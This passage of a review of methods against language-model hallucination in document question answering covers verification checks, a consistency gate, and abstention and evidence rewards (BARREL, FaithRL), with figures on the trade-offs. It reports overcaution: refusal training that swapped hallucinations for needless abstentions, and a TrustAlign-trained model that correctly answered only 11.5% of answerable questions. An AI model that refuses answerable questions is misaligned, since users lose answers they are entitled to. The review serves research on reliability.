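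A short quotation may not show what "it" or "we" refers to. Duran, Tobler and Vallières (2026), in *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, had this problem when collecting claims about which hospitals use which software. One customer's quotation mentioned "our available licenses" but named neither the hospital nor the product. Their system therefore has a model read the whole page to identify both. Five model calls then vote on the claim, each given only the identified hospital and product and the section around the quotation.

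The system's precision was 0.94 and its recall was 0.71. Recall counts only the correct claims that an earlier step had proposed, so the checks rejected about 29% of those claims. Both figures are approximate because one model drafted the answer key and another reversed 14% of the first model's verdicts.

The checking model also needs strict instructions. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models checking legal citations often accepted a passage because it was on the right topic. A new prompt told them to check whether the passage supports the specific claim. GPT-4.1 then caught 87.0% of the hardest wrong citations, up from 51.5%, but it also rejected 30.8% of the sound ones, up from 16.1%. If 100 of 1,000 citations were wrong in this way and the rest were sound, the new prompt would catch about 36 more of the wrong ones and reject about 132 more of the sound ones.

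### An instruction combined with a gate

Hintsanen's full design adds an automatic gate to the instruction. The gate blocks an answer when

$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3} > 0.55,$$

where $A$ measures agreement among three answers, $P$ measures how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and $C$ is the share of the answer's main words that occur in the document.

This gate is poorly suited to catching the Norvale error. If a model answers "Hull" every time, all three measures are 1 and $S = 0$, so the answer passes. If it answers "Yorkshire" every time, $C$ is 0 but $S$ is only 0.33, so that answer passes too. The experiment showed the same weakness on questions where two sources disagreed. With the gate alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hallucinated on 70% of them, because the models consistently gave an answer that appeared in the text.

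Together, the instruction and the gate gave 96% to 98% accuracy and hallucination rates of 0% to 4%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the instruction alone did just as well on the 50 questions. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate improved the result by one question. It helped that model much more on the questions without any text, where abstentions rose from 62 to 100. The gate requires generating at least four answers instead of one.

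### Outside records

Comparing an answer with an outside database tests whether it is true, not whether the document supports it. The database may also lack the information needed to check the answer. In *An Automated LLM-based Pipeline for Asset-Level Database Creation to Assess Deforestation Impact*, Menon and Serban (2025) extracted information about mines, oil facilities and power plants from company filings. They compared the results with a commercial database and then with web searches. For the 14 companies they could assess, the two checks together covered between 6% and 33% of the extracted assets. They could not check unnamed assets, such as natural gas fields mentioned only in general terms.

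Some mismatches were not errors. The database placed Chino Mine in the USA, while web sources placed it in New Mexico, USA, and the comparison scored this as a failure. Storing city, region and country separately would avoid that. A new plant like Norvale's may not be in any outside record.

### Rewards for abstaining

Ordinary training often rewards guessing, so developers have tried giving abstentions a reward of their own. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *BARREL*, first trained models on examples that explore several answers and then either choose one or admit uncertainty. They then gave 1 point for a correct answer, −0.5 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering has the higher expected reward when

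$$p - (1-p) > -0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.25.$$

An 8-billion-parameter model scored about 61.5% on a reliability measure that credits abstentions but penalizes excessive ones, compared with 39.3% after training on another model's reasoning. The higher-scoring version abstained on 29.7% of questions, and its accuracy was 40.7%. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy to 47.2% but almost eliminated abstentions. When Yang and colleagues scored abstentions the same as wrong answers, the model almost never abstained, even after learning from examples how to abstain.

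These questions came without source documents, so the result is about what a model remembers. The threshold is also a design choice. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the common reward scheme of 1, 0 and −1 sets the threshold at 50% for every question, and proposes a reward that varies with the question's difficulty.

### Rewards for supported steps

In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer from supplied documents. They made some test questions unanswerable by removing one necessary document and leaving the related ones, much as the Norvale text leaves out only the location. During training, a verifier checked each reasoning step against the evidence. The training method reinforced only the supported steps in answers that scored well and penalized the unsupported steps in answers that scored badly.

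These are averages over three datasets for Llama 3.1 8B. "Correct" includes proper abstentions, and the last column is what remains after the other two:

| Method | Correct | Hallucinated | Wrongly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 62.3% | 30.4% | 7.3% |
| Training on examples of refusal (R-Tuning) | 62.3% | 12.0% | 25.7% |
| Rewards for correct final answers | 80.7% | 16.1% | 3.2% |
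| Rewards that also penalize hallucination (TruthRL) | 81.2% | 13.1% | 5.7% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 5.9% |

Training on refusals removed many hallucinations but mostly replaced them with needless abstentions. FaithRL avoided most of those abstentions. In a Qwen model, it also raised the share of supported steps from 51.4% to 82.5%. It took about 14% more computing time than rewarding final answers alone, and it needs training data that identifies the evidence for each question. Nie and colleagues also used the name FaithRL for a separate method for small reasoning models. Their method cuts a reasoning trace at an unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there.

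The unanswerable examples have to be hard. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), models handled 95% of unanswerable questions properly when the accompanying text was random, but only 74% to 77% when it was on topic. A model trained or tested only on random text could look safe and still give an unstated answer such as "Hull". Developers are also extending this kind of training to models that search for their own evidence, as in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026).

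### How many right answers does each measure lose?

Published rates allow a rough count of the wrong answers that a measure removes and the right ones it loses:

| Measure | Compared with | Wrong answers removed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatExtract's follow-up questions, GPT-4 | No follow-up questions | 222 | 20 |
| BARREL, per 1,000 questions | Rewarding only correct answers | 229 | 65 |
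| Duran and colleagues' checks | Keeping every proposed claim | about 1,400 | about 1,400 |

The table does not rank the methods, because the ratio depends on how often the fact is missing. About 95% of ChatExtract's test sentences lacked the data, so it had many opportunities to remove errors. By contrast, about 75% of the proposed claims in Duran and colleagues' set were already correct.

Losing one right answer for each wrong one removed can still be worthwhile. Duran and colleagues consider wrongly listing a customer more harmful than missing one, because the error could persuade a hospital to buy unsuitable software. They could also loosen the checks by using the five votes as a confidence score, which gave 0.90 precision at 0.90 recall. This would keep about 900 more correct claims and about 260 more wrong ones.

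Some training makes models refuse too often. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model trained with a method called TrustAlign refused 96.6% of the unanswerable questions in one dataset but correctly answered only 11.5% of the answerable ones.

### Suppress the inference or label it?

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when it recognizes that it is guessing. ChatExtract and Duran and colleagues' system discard unsupported values, and BARREL trains a model to say only that it does not know. Zhao and colleagues want the model to give its best answer with a warning that the documents do not support it. In training, they reward the model for choosing correctly between quoting evidence and giving this warning.

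Labelling keeps inferences that a user may want. A doctor may need a likely diagnosis, and a supplier planning a warehouse may prefer "probably Yorkshire" to no information. Suppressing an inference can also leave the user to guess, possibly with less relevant information than the model has.

The main objection to labels is that they are unreliable. After Zhao and colleagues' training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model recognized missing evidence in 74.9% of unanswerable questions about scientific papers, up from 42.2%, but still gave no warning on the remaining quarter. Its score on answerable questions also fell from 78.8% to 74.3%. The training did not score answers that came with a warning, so it did not reward better guesses.

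People may also overlook a correct label. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, describes a public database of plants and animals with thousands of unreviewed values for whether a species is toxic to pets. Wang notes that these values require inference, and the model marked only 41.5% of them as high confidence. They carry a warning that they are for information only. Wang acknowledges that someone could still mistake them for care advice but argues that publishing them openly lets others audit them.

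For questions about what a document states, the better default is to keep inferences out of the answer and give them separately if the user wants them, as the Norvale record does. A user who needs a planning estimate can read the entry for "Yorkshire" and decide whether to accept its missing premise. If a wrong value could do serious harm, as with a drug dose or a pet's safety, the form should leave out the inferred entry unless someone qualified will review it.
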